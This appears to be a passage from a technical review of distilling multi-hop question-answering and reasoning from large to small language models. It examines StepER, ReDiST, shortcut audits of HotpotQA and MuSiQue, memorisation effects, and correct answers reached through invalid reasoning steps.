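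The problem comes partly from the teacher's records, because the teacher skips searches for facts it has memorized. A student that imitates this skips the searches without having memorized the facts. Liu and colleagues then kept only the records in which the teacher looked everything up. The student now searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6, so the gap closed rose from 31% to 85%. This score is 9.7 points above ordinary distillation and 15.3 points above the untrained model. The abstract mistakenly gives 15.3 points as the gain over ordinary distillation on HotpotQA.

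On-policy training gave a similar result, 56.2. *OPDSearch+* (2026) used on-policy distillation with search to train a 3-billion-parameter student from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. It reports an exact match of 45.8 for the student on HotpotQA, about 5 points above a model of the same size that had learned to search by reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues also gave the small model the evidence that the teacher had found for 926 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, all of which the teacher had answered correctly. The small model got 74.7% right. They compare this with 47.9% and conclude that the main bottleneck is finding information, not reasoning. The comparison overstates the benefit of the evidence, because the 47.9% comes from questions that the teacher often got wrong. Search was probably the larger problem, but it wasn't the only one, since the small model still got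 about a quarter of the 926 questions wrong when it had the right evidence.

### StepER: training on unfinished searches

A student that searches repeatedly has to reason well from incomplete evidence. Ordinary distillation doesn't train it to do this, because each training example pairs the teacher's complete reasoning with all the passages the teacher found. *STEPER* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) also trained students on the intermediate stages.

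They divide the work into starting with the passages from the first search, extending the reasoning as more passages arrive, and drawing the conclusion. Suppose that the teacher took $n$ steps, writing $r_s$ after fetching the passages $D_s$, with the answer in $r_n$. Leaving weights aside, the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log P_S(r_1,\dots,r_s \mid x, D_1,\dots,D_s)$$

Ordinary distillation uses only the last term, $s=n$. StepER turns a question that took four steps into four training examples, and in the first, the student learns to write one step and stop.

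The three stages also have weights that change during training. If $L_j$ is the loss for stage $j$, the student minimises the sum of

$$\frac{L_j}{2\sigma_j^2} + \log \sigma_j$$

where $\sigma_j$ is a number learned along with everything else. For a fixed $L_j$, this expression is smallest when $\sigma_j^2 = L_j$, which gives the stage a weight of $1/(2L_j)$. Stages that the student still finds hard therefore count for less until it improves. The effect was small. With equal weights, the exact match on HotpotQA was 50.4 instead of 51.0.

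The teacher was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the main student was the 8-billion-parameter version. Both models could search up to five times, and each query came from the reasoning so far. Lee and colleagues trained on about 30,600 HotpotQA questions, 33,600 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5,500 from MuSiQue, and tested on 500 from each. They scored answers by exact match.

| Model | Searches | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
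|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, untrained | None | 29.2 | 29.8 | 8.7 |
| 70 billion (teacher) | None | 40.6 | 45.5 | 16.2 |
| 8 billion, untrained | One | 38.3 | 36.0 | 11.2 |
| 70 billion (teacher) | One | 45.3 | 51.0 | 19.8 |
| 8 billion, untrained | Repeated | 43.4 | 41.8 | 17.2 |
| 8 billion, ordinary distillation | Repeated | 46.4 | 60.1 | 20.9 |
| 8 billion, StepER | Repeated | 51.0 | 63.6 | 23.6 |
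| 70 billion (teacher) | Repeated | 49.6 | 60.2 | 24.3 |

The StepER student scored well within the margin of error of its teacher on all three tests. On HotpotQA, it gained 7.6 points over the untrained model, more than chance would explain, while ordinary distillation gained 3.0.

Lee and colleagues report that StepER improves on ordinary distillation by an average of 9.5%. This is a relative gain, equal to 4.7 points on a looser measure that counts an answer as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text. The difference is probably real when the three tests are pooled, but it is less certain on any single test.

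Part of the gain came from better searching. The StepER student found 74% of the relevant HotpotQA passages, compared with 70% after ordinary distillation and 53% for a single search. Because the student's own reasoning supplies the queries, it finds less evidence when a step is badly worded.

Lee and colleagues also checked the reasoning steps, which few of these papers do. They took HotpotQA questions that come with two sub-questions each, and GPT-4o judged whether a trace contained enough information to answer them. The untrained student's traces scored 66.7%. Ordinary distillation lowered this to 63.0%, even though the student answered slightly more of the questions correctly. StepER raised it to 72.0%, a little above the teacher's 70.4%. Ordinary distillation apparently improved the answers without improving the reasoning, although a difference of a few points is weak evidence when a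 language model is the judge.

### Rewriting the student's own drafts

Search makes it hard to tell good reasoning from good queries. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, avoided the problem by supplying the paragraphs, including irrelevant ones. Their question was which traces a particular student learns most from. The main student was Qwen3-8B, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model edited its drafts of answers to 4,000 MuSiQue questions. The method, ReDiST, has four steps:

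1. The student writes four drafts for each question, and a program selects one, preferring drafts with the right answer.
2. The larger model writes four edited versions. If the draft was right, it clarifies the reasoning and removes unsupported claims. If the draft was wrong, it also sees the correct answer and repairs the reasoning to fit the evidence.
3. A copy of the untrained student reads each version together with the question and paragraphs. The program keeps versions that lead the copy to the right answer, and picks the one that makes it most confident in that answer.
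4. The student trains on the selected traces, with each repaired trace repeated four times.

The loss also corrects for the small weight that ordinary training gives to the answer. It mixes the average loss over all tokens with the average over answer tokens alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.15$$

With a 200-token trace and a 4-token answer, the answer normally has 4/204, or about 2%, of the weight. Here it has 0.85 × 2% + 15%, or about 17%.

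The following exact-match scores are for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from each test, after training on MuSiQue only. The last comparison method, MBT-R, also has a larger model rewrite the student's drafts.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Correct answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
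| MBT-R | 57.9 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Training on bare answers raised the MuSiQue score by 22 points but did not raise scores on the other two tests. ReDiST, which trains on reasoning traces, adds just 2 points over bare answers on MuSiQue but 14 on HotpotQA. This suggests that the students learned something more general from the traces about connecting pieces of evidence.

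That conclusion depends on the training set, though. When Li, Shi and colleagues trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA instead, the advantage of traces on HotpotQA almost disappeared, with 63.0 for bare answers and 63.8 for ReDiST. On MuSiQue, now an unfamiliar test, ReDiST still led by 53.6 to 48.2.

The untrained model's scores are also too low. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and if a Qwen response ended without a properly marked answer, the scoring program read its first line, which contained only the marker that opens the reasoning, so the response scored zero however good the reasoning was. Some of the gain over the untrained model therefore comes only from learning to finish in the right format. This affects comparisons between trained students less. With 1,000 questions, these comparisons have a margin of error of about 4 points, so ReDiST and MBT-R are indistinguishable on HotpotQA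 and MuSiQue but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The student's drafts mattered. When the larger model wrote traces from scratch, with the same evidence and access to answers, the student's score fell from 63.3 to 57.0 on HotpotQA and from 68.6 to 48.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Editing changed about 1% of the tokens in drafts that were already right and 30% in those that needed repair. A student seems to learn best from sound reasoning in nearly its own words, as in the earlier experiments where teacher and student wrote programming solutions together.

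### Three tests with the same name

Three models of similar size scored about 51 on HotpotQA. Kang's 7-billion-parameter student scored 51.2, the StepER student 51.0, and Qwen3-8B 50.3 without any distillation. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the two students had to find their evidence, while Qwen3-8B had it in the prompt. The grading also differed. A language model judged the answers from Kang's student, and the other two scores are exact matches. The scoring method alone can make a large difference, since the StepER student's score rises from 51.0 to 61.0 on the looser measure.

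A closed-book score depends heavily on what the model has memorised. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, without documents, got an exact match of 29.4 on HotpotQA but only 13.1 on MuSiQue. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) gives a closed-book figure of 67% for HotpotQA when a model had to offer its best guess. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, which language models know well. A distilled student can therefore score higher by recalling more facts or guessing more readily, without any change in how it combines facts.

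When the paragraphs are supplied, the student no longer has to rely mostly on memory. It has to pick out the relevant sentences and connect them, which is closer to the skill that distillation is supposed to pass on. But the answer is usually in the text, and a student may find it from one clue without making the connection. The amount of text matters too. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) reports that a Gemini model reached an exact match of 63.1 on HotpotQA when it searched a shared pool of passages, and 53.5 when the passages were scattered through one long text, though the questions were not the same.

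With search, the score also depends on the queries, the search engine, when the model stops searching and how well it can use the tool. A strong teacher still answers partly from memory, which its student can't copy. In *Hi-Q*'s experiments, GPT-5 often named the intermediate person or thing in a query before any search had found it.

Retention ratios change with the available evidence, even without training. On HotpotQA, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model achieved 72% of the 70-billion-parameter model's score from memory, 85% with one search and 88% with repeated search.

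Search doesn't always bring small and large models closer. *FutureMind* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models without further training on 2WikiMultiHopQA. From memory, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.8% and the 72-billion-parameter model 38.2%. One search raised the small model's score to 24.0% but lowered the large one's to 31.0%, perhaps because irrelevant passages distracted it. Repeated search gives a model more facts but also requires more decisions, which it can get wrong. With repeated search, the small model scored 41.0% and the large one 72.6%. The small model therefore beat the large one without search, but its share of the large model's score was only 56% when both searched repeatedly, compared with 77% when both searched once.

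## HotpotQA questions that can be answered without combining two facts

A single search gave Kang's 7-billion-parameter student most of the benefit of tools on HotpotQA, but none on MuSiQue. One likely reason is that many HotpotQA questions don't need two facts.

One bridge question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve at Lomako, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects. The intended route has two hops:

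1. The paragraph on the reserve names the animal, the bonobo.
2. The paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee.

Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, so a model can go straight to that paragraph, look for a former name and answer correctly without finding out which animal lives in the reserve.

### Readers that see one paragraph or one sentence

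The example comes from *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, a 2019 paper in which Min, Wallace and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from Google, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model proposed an answer and gave a score for the possibility that the paragraph contained no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model can't combine information from different paragraphs, yet it reached an F1 of 67.1 in the distractor setting, where the best published system at the time had 69.8.

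People can take the same shortcut. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored an F1 of 87.4 when given all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without the paragraph that identifies the bridge.

Min and colleagues also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both facts | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught, when several universities appear |
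| Other paragraphs too easy to rule out | 35 | The government post of an actress, when only one actress has such a post |
| Part of the question is redundant | 26 | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, "father of modern American shipbuilding", when it had one founder |
| Asks for a single fact | 8 | The release date of an album |
| Faulty or ambiguous answer | 4 | – |

The Wilson interval for 27 out of 100 is 19% to 36%, so the share is uncertain but well under half. The 35 questions in the second row may still need two hops when a system searches all of Wikipedia, which has many actresses with government posts. Up to 62 of the 100 questions would then need both facts, so HotpotQA is a better test for students that search than for students that are given ten paragraphs.

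Comparison questions, about a fifth of the development set, are also more likely to require combining two facts. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on questions such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, used an even more limited reader, which scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. For example, the question of where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office can be answered by matching its words to a sentence that describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi.

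Picking a sentence is easier than extracting an answer from it, so 57.2% may overstate how many questions need only one fact. But the same model scored only 88.0% on SQuAD, where nearly all questions need just one, so some of its failures on HotpotQA must be ordinary reading errors.

### Misleading paragraphs

A reader with such limits shows that shortcuts exist. To test whether ordinary models rely on them, *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) adds paragraphs that lead a model to a wrong answer if it skips the first hop. One question asks what title Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a football statistics body's 1992 vote. Only one of the original paragraphs mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer, World's Best Goalkeeper, without identifying the father. The added paragraph gives someone else the title of World's Best Defender. A model that has identified the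 father, Peter Schmeichel, can ignore it.

Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. With the added paragraphs, their baseline model's exact-match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer included text from an added paragraph 96% of the time.

Training on similar paragraphs raised the score to 37.7. A model that also learned to mark the supporting facts scored 44.7, almost the same as its 45.1 on the ordinary questions. Learning to identify the evidence seems to make a model less likely to answer without combining the two facts.

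If a model's score recovers after training on misleading paragraphs, that doesn't prove the model combines facts. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's irrelevant paragraphs with real ones that misled their model, which read one paragraph at a time, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on similar paragraphs, its F1 rose to 60.1. It still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have found other shortcuts.

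### Sub-questions and missing facts

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split each of 1,000 bridge questions into two parts. An annotator checked the parts and removed questions that don't need two hops. One of the original questions asks in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. A model correctly answered 1999, but when asked separately which film it was, it chose "True Lies" instead of "End of Days".

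Three leading models failed at least one part of 50% to 60% of the questions they had answered correctly. If small differences in wording are accepted, the share is 38% to 49%, based on the published counts.

Some of these failures probably have little to do with skipped hops. In 9% to 17% of all cases, a model answered the whole question correctly but got its second part wrong, although the two have the same answer. Skipping the first hop can't explain this pattern. These models had trained mostly on longer questions, and the unfamiliar wording of the shorter ones may have confused them.

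Removing a fact avoids the problem of new wording. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, asked each question twice, leaving out a different supporting paragraph each time. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers and $s(a)$ is the model's confidence in answer $a$, the test keeps

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

If the answer $\hat{a}$ is right, the model could have answered without having both facts. XLNet, a strong model at the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from answers it could not reach this way. A much simpler model from 2018 had about as many such points, so most of the progress since then had come from better use of shortcuts.

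The 17.5 points probably underestimate how much XLNet combined facts. A model may guess well when one paragraph is missing and still use both when it has them. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that the test is unfair to a model that has already learned the missing fact and connects it correctly.

They therefore proposed a stricter test in which the model must also recognise when the evidence is incomplete. The model gets credit for an answer only if it judges both incomplete versions and the complete one correctly. On this test, the F1 that XLNet could reach by handling the facts separately fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

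### How MuSiQue blocks the shortcuts

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote each question as a whole, without seeing the irrelevant paragraphs that would accompany it. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead built each question from smaller ones so that they could test every link between the smaller questions.

Suppose that a model answers each hop correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can answer the last hop alone with probability $r$. It gets through $k$ hops with probability $p^k$, so skipping the earlier hops pays off whenever

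$$r > p^k$$

With $p = 0.8$ and four hops, $p^k$ is 0.41, and a shortcut that works half the time beats honest work. Lowering $r$ took several steps:

1. They collected single-fact questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia.
2. They paired two questions when the answer to the first was a name in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) goes with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).
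3. They dropped a pair if trained models could usually answer the first question without any document, or the second with the linking name blanked out.
4. They joined the surviving pairs into chains and trees of two to four hops. No test question shares a sub-question, an answer to one or a supporting paragraph with the training set.
5. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The irrelevant ones came from paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, which makes them harder to rule out.
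6. Crowd workers turned each set of parts into one question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

With training sets of equal size, a model limited to one paragraph had an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Step 3 of MuSiQue's construction removed nearly three quarters of the candidates for the second question. Without that step, the model's F1 on MuSiQue would have been 59.2, and with an ordinary random split it would have been 85.1.

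MuSiQue also has a version in which every question appears a second time without the evidence for one of its parts. When the one-paragraph reader had to distinguish questions with complete evidence from those without it, as well as answer, its score fell from 35.7 to 2.3.

When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter on the finished MuSiQue questions, 79% of the later sub-questions passed, so a model could still answer about a fifth without the link. Some questions are also awkward to read. One asks for the German population of Brazil, described as a "colonial holding in Aruba's continent" that Prazeres's country governed. People had an F1 of 78.0 on MuSiQue and 84.5 on HotpotQA. The filters also relied on models from 2021 or earlier, which had memorised far less than current ones.

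### Facts that the model already knows

*Hi-Q* illustrates this last weakness on MuSiQue, where GPT-5 reached an exact match of 25.0 without documents, nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's score. On HotpotQA, the model in *From Crawled to Published* scored 67% without documents when giving its best guess, compared with 86% for the full system with documents. When told not to guess, the same model gave no correct answers, so a closed-book score also depends heavily on the prompt.

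A model may have memorised HotpotQA or only the Wikipedia facts behind it. Developers can search the training data for copies of test questions, as they do for GSM8K, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that such checks can't detect whether a model already knows the facts.

A model that answers from memory still reasons in two steps if it recalls two facts and combines them. But it may instead associate the question directly with the answer. Without documents, one language model correctly named Mike Medavoy as a founder of the company that distributed the film "UHF", but the answer alone doesn't show whether it identified the company first. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports interventions on models' internal computations, which suggest that direct recall plays a larger part in weaker models and on harder questions. If so, a small student may depend on direct recall more than its teacher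 does.

As one remedy, *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) keeps only the HotpotQA questions that a model answers correctly with documents and wrongly without them. This leaves a different set of questions for every model, so a fair comparison of teacher and student would need questions that neither can answer from memory.

Another remedy is to change the facts, as Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) did in *CRiT-QA*. They had a language model replace the answer at every hop of MuSiQue questions with an invented one and rewrite the paragraphs to match. They then added paragraphs that create false trails, each branching off the correct chain at a different hop. The table below gives exact-match scores, and its last column is the small model's score divided by the large model's.

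| Evidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts | 34.96 | 59.08 | 59 |
| Invented facts | 24.77 | 50.86 | 49 |
| Invented facts and false trails | 19.30 | 47.74 | 40 |
| No paragraphs | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

On HotpotQA, the ratio between these two models was 78%. They aren't teacher and student, but a retention ratio could easily shrink in the same way. (The paper also gives Gemini's score in the third row as 44.27, which would make the ratio 44%.)

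Weaker models don't always lose more. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 38% of its score between MuSiQue and CRiT-QA, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22%. Invented facts also contradict what a model has memorised, so a model that can combine the facts may still answer wrongly because it relied on its memory instead of the text.

### StepGap: looking for missing evidence at each step

In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model search for answers to 82 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and people labelled each of the resulting 181 steps. About 59% of the steps had a gap, meaning that the evidence contradicted the step, concerned the wrong thing, or was relevant but didn't establish the claim.

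The automatic checker has two parts. GPT-4.1-mini checks that the step is on topic and looks for a quotation to support it, then a small classifier judges whether the quotation supports the claim. Ji and colleagues distilled this checker into Qwen students using 1,000 steps it labelled.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of steps on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

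| Labeller | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Second person | – | 0.704 |
| Teacher checker | 0.720 | 0.284 |
| Distilled checker, 7 billion | 0.626 | 0.264 |
| Distilled checker, 8 billion | 0.603 | 0.060 |

Ji and colleagues emphasise that the 7-billion-parameter student retains 87% of its teacher's F1. But a program that marked every step as a gap would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving it a higher F1 than the teacher's, 0.74, and a kappa of 0. By kappa, the teacher agrees only weakly with people, and the larger student hardly at all. The comparison with people may be a little harsh on the checkers, because the 0.704 for people covers only whether a gap exists, while the checkers' values may also depend on its type.

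The 7-billion-parameter student had learned its own shortcut. One question asks where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. In the evidence, the fortress is described as the citadel of St. Petersburg. The student found this quotation and passed the step without checking whether it gave the designer's place of death. About half of the gaps it missed followed this pattern. The designer did die in St. Petersburg, so a model could make the same mistake and still answer correctly.

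The teacher checker found a gap in 12 of the 13 responses with correct answers and in 56 of the 69 with wrong ones. Ji and colleagues conclude that many correct answers lack full evidence. This is plausible, since the model can fill a gap from memory. But a checker this weak will wrongly flag many responses, and 13 is a very small sample.

They also used the checker to reward good steps during reinforcement learning. This raised a Qwen model's average exact match from 32.1 to 35.4, and the distilled checker gave about half that gain. With a Llama model, the same rewards lowered the score from 28.1 to 25.4.

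### Do shortcuts affect teacher and student alike?

The shortcuts found in these audits distort a retention ratio even if they help teacher and student equally, because every easy question adds to both scores and pulls the ratio towards 100%. Giving both models the same questions controls for shortcuts best when the comparison is between two students that start from the same model and differ only in their training.

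Suppose that 60% of the questions need one fact. A teacher answers 80% of these and 60% of the rest, and a student answers 75% and 30%. Their scores are

$$0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.72 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.57$$

The retention ratio is 79%, but on the questions that need two facts it is only 50%.

The reply also fails when the models use shortcuts to different degrees. A teacher that remembers more Wikipedia facts than the student gains more from shortcuts, which makes the student look worse at reasoning than it is. Training the student on HotpotQA can make it look better than it is, because it may learn the dataset's shortcuts along with its answers.

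The high retention ratios on HotpotQA, such as 91% for Kang's largest student with tools, are therefore poor evidence that students keep their teachers' multi-hop reasoning. Some of the gains are better supported. StepER gains 6.4 points on MuSiQue, slightly more than the margin of error of about 5 points. Kang's finding that repeated search beats a single search is also stronger on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA.

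Shortcuts are a bigger concern for the ReDiST students, because their prompts included the paragraphs. Their 14-point advantage on HotpotQA over students trained on answers alone could partly reflect better use of shortcuts. The 5-point advantage on MuSiQue, after training on 2WikiMultiHopQA, is more convincing evidence that they combine facts.

Each doubt about a student needs a different control:

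| Doubt | Control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The student never identified the bridge | Ask the sub-questions separately | Unfamiliar wording can cause failures |
| One paragraph was enough | Remove one of the facts | The student may know the missing fact |
| The other paragraphs were too easy to rule out | Test on MuSiQue | Its filters used older models |
| The student remembered the answer | Remove all documents, or invent the facts | Prompts affect guessing, and invented facts conflict with memory |

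The second and fourth controls work best together. If the facts are invented, a student can't fill in a missing one from memory, so a right answer without the linking paragraph must come from a shortcut or a lucky guess. Running this test on the same student before and after distillation would show whether it learned to connect the facts or to skip the connection more often.

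## Correct answers with invalid steps

The audits of HotpotQA use a model's answers to infer whether it combined two facts. Reading the model's written steps is more direct, but it involves asking separately whether the answer is right, whether the steps are valid, and whether the steps produced the answer.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer with invalid steps. A model has to find 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and that the answer is 12. Both steps are wrong, because 15% is 0.15 and 80 × 0.2 is 16. The steps can't have produced the answer, since following them correctly would have given 16. A model can also write valid steps that had no influence on its answer, as when it has memorised the answer to a GSM8K problem.

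A program can check the answer, and a careful reader can usually check the steps. Testing whether the steps produced the answer requires an experiment, such as changing the steps to see whether the answer changes.

### Small models with right answers and flawed steps

Advani tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as released. The models answered questions from GSM8K, HotpotQA and a school science set under four prompts, producing 10,734 traces. Three language models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

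The table gives the share of right answers that came with a flawed trace.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7 | 83.8 |
| Average | 55.4 | 67.9 |

These numbers are alarming, but the 0.8 threshold doesn't separate valid traces from invalid ones. A two-step trace with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one completely wrong step scores 0.8 and counts as sound.

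The judges agreed with each other fairly well (kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps). But they were all language models, which may make the same mistakes, and StepGap's automatic checker agreed only weakly with people.

The HotpotQA figure also mixes errors of recall with errors of reasoning, because three of the four prompts supplied no documents and the models had to remember the facts. A wrong date counts as a flawed step even if the model connects its facts properly. Many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one fact, so a mistake about another may not affect the answer. When Advani supplied the right documents, the step scores on HotpotQA rose by 0.51 to 0.93 standard deviations.

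Advani also didn't distil any of these models, so the figures describe small models in general and can't show whether distillation makes flawed steps more or less common.

### Why a reader of LaMDA's traces found so few

In 2022, Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA reached the right answer on GSM8K and found flawed steps in two, or 4%. Chance can't explain the gap between that rate and the other study's 55%. A rough calculation suggests that the two studies counted different kinds of flaw.

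LaMDA solved about 14% of GSM8K, or 140 of every 1,000 problems, and about 6 of those 140 answers were right by chance. If all 860 wrong answers came from flawed traces, fewer than 1 in 100 flawed traces reached the right answer. A hypothetical model that solves 800 of the 1,000 problems, with flawed steps behind 55.4% of its right answers, would have 443 flawed traces with right answers and at most 200 with wrong ones. At least 69% of its flawed traces would then reach the right answer.

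A real mistake in an arithmetic solution usually changes the final number, so most of the flaws that Advani's judges marked on GSM8K were probably harmless, such as a loosely worded claim or a poorly justified step. Some may resemble the 15% example, in which the model could evidently get the answer without its written steps. Modern models of this size are much better at arithmetic than LaMDA was, so they should get answers this way more often.

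LaMDA's right answers also came mostly from easy problems, where there is less to get wrong. Wei's 4% may be too low for a small student on harder problems, but 55% is probably much too high an estimate of serious mistakes.

### Problems whose steps a program can check

A program that can check every step removes disputes about judges. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a collection of artificial problems modelled on GSM8K, in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. A program generates each problem and records which quantities depend on which.

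In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which are irrelevant. How many organs does a salt marsh have? Numbers wrap round at 23, much as hours do at 12, so the solution goes like this:

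1. Each manatee has 18 ilea.
2. Each salt marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees.
3. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands.
4. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which wraps round to 16.
5. Each salt marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which wraps round to 14.

The program checks that every step uses the quantities the problem calls for, that those quantities are already defined, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity asked for. If step 4 added the 21 manatees instead of the 21 salivary glands, the total would be the same but the trace would be invalid. The program doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, so a few traces pass despite ending in a wrong answer.

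Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The traces came from the generator instead of a teacher model. They were all valid and had no unnecessary steps, so they were better training data than any real teacher model provides. The table shows results on 4,096 problems of each length.

| Operations | Right answer (%) | Right answer and valid trace (%) | Share of right answers with an invalid trace (%) |
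|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 53.2 | 21.4 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 |

Accuracy was 100.0% across all familiar lengths combined. On the longest problems, it fell to 58.0%, and nearly a third of the correct answers had invalid traces.

One might suspect that invalid traces get luckier as problems get longer, but the published counts show otherwise. Write $a$ for the share of right answers, $u$ for the share of traces that are invalid, and $g$ for the chance that an invalid trace ends in the right answer. The share of right answers with an invalid trace is then

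$$\frac{u\,g}{a}, \qquad \text{which at 23 operations is} \qquad \frac{0.576 \times 0.318}{0.580} \approx 0.316$$

From 20 to 23 operations, $g$ stays at about a third. The change comes from $u$, which rises from 1% at 15 operations to 58% at 23. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of valid steps on problems where a model often goes wrong, which for a small student are the hard ones.

The value of $g$ is unusually high here because iGSM has only 23 possible numbers and many zeros. Of the 750 invalid traces that reached right answers at 23 operations, 377 passed the other checks but had a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are rarer in ordinary arithmetic, as LaMDA's results on GSM8K suggest, so the 31.6%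 shouldn't be applied to GSM8K.

A reader could find about half of the 750 faults only by comparing the trace with the problem. In these 384 traces, the model defined every symbol and did every sum correctly. Most of the other faults were traces that the program couldn't parse. None of the 750 was an arithmetic error, whereas arithmetic was the T5 students' main weakness.

### Training on scrambled and borrowed traces

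Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces to see how much their content mattered. They trained some models on traces from other problems, and others on traces whose opening sentences had their tokens shuffled.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations (%) | 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
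| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on problems paired with reasoning traces from other problems solved 82% of the test problems whose length was familiar from training. Given a question about newts and lizards, it wrote steps about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the right answer. For this model, the steps clearly didn't produce the answer.

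The model that wrote no trace scored higher than the one that wrote irrelevant traces, so these results don't show that irrelevant traces help. Most of the test problems were short, and both models could solve short ones internally. On problems with 20 or more operations, both scored only slightly above the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering 0.

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences, which hold about a fifth of the tokens, made no measurable difference. None of this model's own traces passed the check, which was inevitable because each one opened with jumbled text, but the rest of each trace was readable. The early sentences tend to contain the simplest values, which the model apparently didn't need to write out properly.

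With 30% of sentences scrambled, accuracy on problems with 20 operations was about half that of the model trained on valid traces, but more than twice that of the model with no trace. The written steps evidently helped on long problems, so a trace can be useful to a model even if it isn't a valid solution from beginning to end.

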